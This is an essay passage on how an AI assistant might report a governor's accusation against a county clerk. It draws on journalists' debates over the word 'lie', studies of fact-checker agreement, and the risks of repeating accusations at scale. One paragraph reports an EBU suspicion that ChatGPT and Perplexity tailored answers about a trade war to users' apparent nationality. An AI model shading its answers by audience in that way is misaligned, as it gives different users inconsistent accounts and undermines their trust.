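Common Dreams (2017) quotes the journalist Sam Biddle's objection that under this standard "you could literally never say someone is lying unless you're talking about yourself." Other journalists think evidence can show that someone is lying, but disagree about how much they need. NPR's public editor argued that repeating a claim despite incontrovertible evidence against it is one sign of an intent to deceive. Eugene Kiely of FactCheck.org told Poynter (2017) that repetition isn't evidence of lying, and that he would want something like internal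 emails showing the speakers knew the claim was false.

Biddle's objection is too strong, because journalists have occasionally found such evidence. AP's *News media hesitate to use ‘lie’ for Trump’s misstatements* recounts how Glenn Kessler, the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker, started his column in 2011 but first used the word for a politician after a plea deal by Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen. Kessler thought the deal proved deliberate dishonesty about hush money. He still didn't use the word for a claim about tax cuts that Trump had made 88 times, since Trump might have believed it. NPR also used "lied" later, in a case described in its *Here Lies A Use Of 'Lied'*.

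An assistant has strong reasons to avoid the word "lie", although critics reply that avoiding it protects powerful people. "The governor lied" is a damaging accusation against a named person, and the assistant would be making it in its own voice. NPR's public editor also worried that some listeners would tune out when they heard the word and miss the evidence. The governor's supporters are the users most likely to do that, and they most need to hear about the inquiry.

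An assistant can give users the relevant facts instead. If the governor received the inquiry's report on May 20 and repeated the charge on June 4, the assistant can state both dates, provided it has a source for each. If the clerk calls the governor a liar, the assistant needs to attribute that claim to the clerk.

### Who decides that a claim is refuted

Professional fact-checkers agree more than their critics suggest. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,639 articles from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact and found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The ratings differed for 30% of them, but only one real contradiction remained after the researchers accounted for differences in rating scale, emphasis and timing, and for slight differences between the claims.

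That result covers a narrow set of claims, since only 6.4% of the claims Snopes checked had a match at PolitiFact. An earlier study that Lee and colleagues cite found that fact-checkers agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements. Labels can also make a disagreement look bigger than it is. Snopes gave a "False" rating to a claim that members of Congress had raised their own pay by 21%, while PolitiFact rated a similar claim "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. An assistant can avoid choosing a label by reporting the finding that salaries had not changed since 2009.

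An assistant often has no fact check to cite for a local accusation. Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* found that fact-checkers had examined statements by only 47 of 7,386 state legislators and seven of the more than 1,400 mayors of cities with at least 30,000 people. An assistant asked about a county clerk will usually have to rely on court records, official inquiries and local reporters.

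It is safest for the assistant to report who reached a conclusion and how. A court judgment after a trial normally deserves more weight than an inquiry, and an inquiry that published its evidence deserves more than one that didn't. If the clerk has only denied the charge, the charge is disputed. Official findings can be biased, so if investigators appointed by the governor confirmed the accusation, the answer should mention who appointed them.

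Sometimes an assistant can call a claim false without quoting anyone's verdict. If the governor says the clerk took a bribe while in office in 2019, and county records show the clerk took office in 2022, the assistant can point out that the dates don't match. That refutes the claim about 2019 but not other claims of bribery.

### Private answers repeated at scale

An AI answer seems less harmful than a front-page story because it usually reaches one person, who asked for it and can ask a follow-up question. But that person may be the clerk's employer, and the clerk won't see the answer or have a chance to correct it. Reuters promises to correct its errors openly, but an assistant usually can't reach people who have closed the conversation.

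An assistant may also give the same answer to many people. If a million users ask about the governor's accusation and the assistant omits the status note 1% of the time, ten thousand of them will read the accusation without it. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic argues that Claude's influence on society makes honesty even more important for Claude than for a person. The same reasoning supports careful attribution.

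Private answers can also differ from user to user without anyone noticing. When a Canadian broadcaster asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, it said he had started one mainly against Canada and Mexico. Perplexity told a Belgian broadcaster that the trade war was aimed mainly at the European Union. The EBU suspects that the assistants tailored their answers to the user's apparent nationality, though its study wasn't designed to test this. If assistants also tailor answers to a user's apparent politics, the governor's supporters might see a weaker status note than everyone else.

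Developers should therefore judge a rule by its effect across all the answers it produces. Privacy can still justify giving more detail to a particular user, such as the clerk's lawyer.

### Whether attribution launders smears

A governor could exploit this rule to ruin a clerk. One accusation in an interview would be enough to make assistants repeat it to anyone who asked, possibly for years, and attributing it to the governor would make each repetition look responsible. *Newsworthy accusations and the privilege of neutral reportage* argues that protecting neutral reports encourages journalists to report accusations accurately without caring whether they are true.

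The rule answers part of this objection. An assistant that follows it won't volunteer the accusation to a landlord or include it in an unrelated answer, and must look for evidence for and against the accusation before replying. Silence wouldn't protect the clerk much, because users who ask what the governor said have often heard the accusation already and may never hear about the inquiry if the assistant refuses to discuss it.

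The objection is strongest in the weeks before anyone has investigated, when the assistant can report only an accusation and a denial, and the governor benefits from every repetition. Even after the inquiry reports, some users who believe its finding will still think less of the clerk. A developer could reduce the harm by keeping early answers short and leaving out the names of private people, but some harm will remain under any rule that lets voters learn about the accusation.

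### Whether corrections let developers arbitrate politics

A few developers decide, for a very large number of users, which accusations get a status note and which sources count as reliable. A governor who thinks an assistant is unfair can't vote to replace its developer. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that "aspirations without recourse and oversight risk leaving users empty handed."

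However, leaving out every status note would not make developers neutral, because it would help whichever politician made the most accusations by letting each one reach users unanswered. OpenAI argues that publishing its Model Spec helps outsiders understand and criticize its approach. That is useful, but outsiders can't tell from a published rule how the assistant applies it to a particular governor.

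Requiring each note to cite an outside finding limits the developer's power more directly, because users can check the finding and critics can point to findings the assistant ignored. Developers could also publish the results of tests that swap the politicians' parties, and give people a way to challenge a status note and get a reasoned reply, which should be open to both the clerk and the governor.
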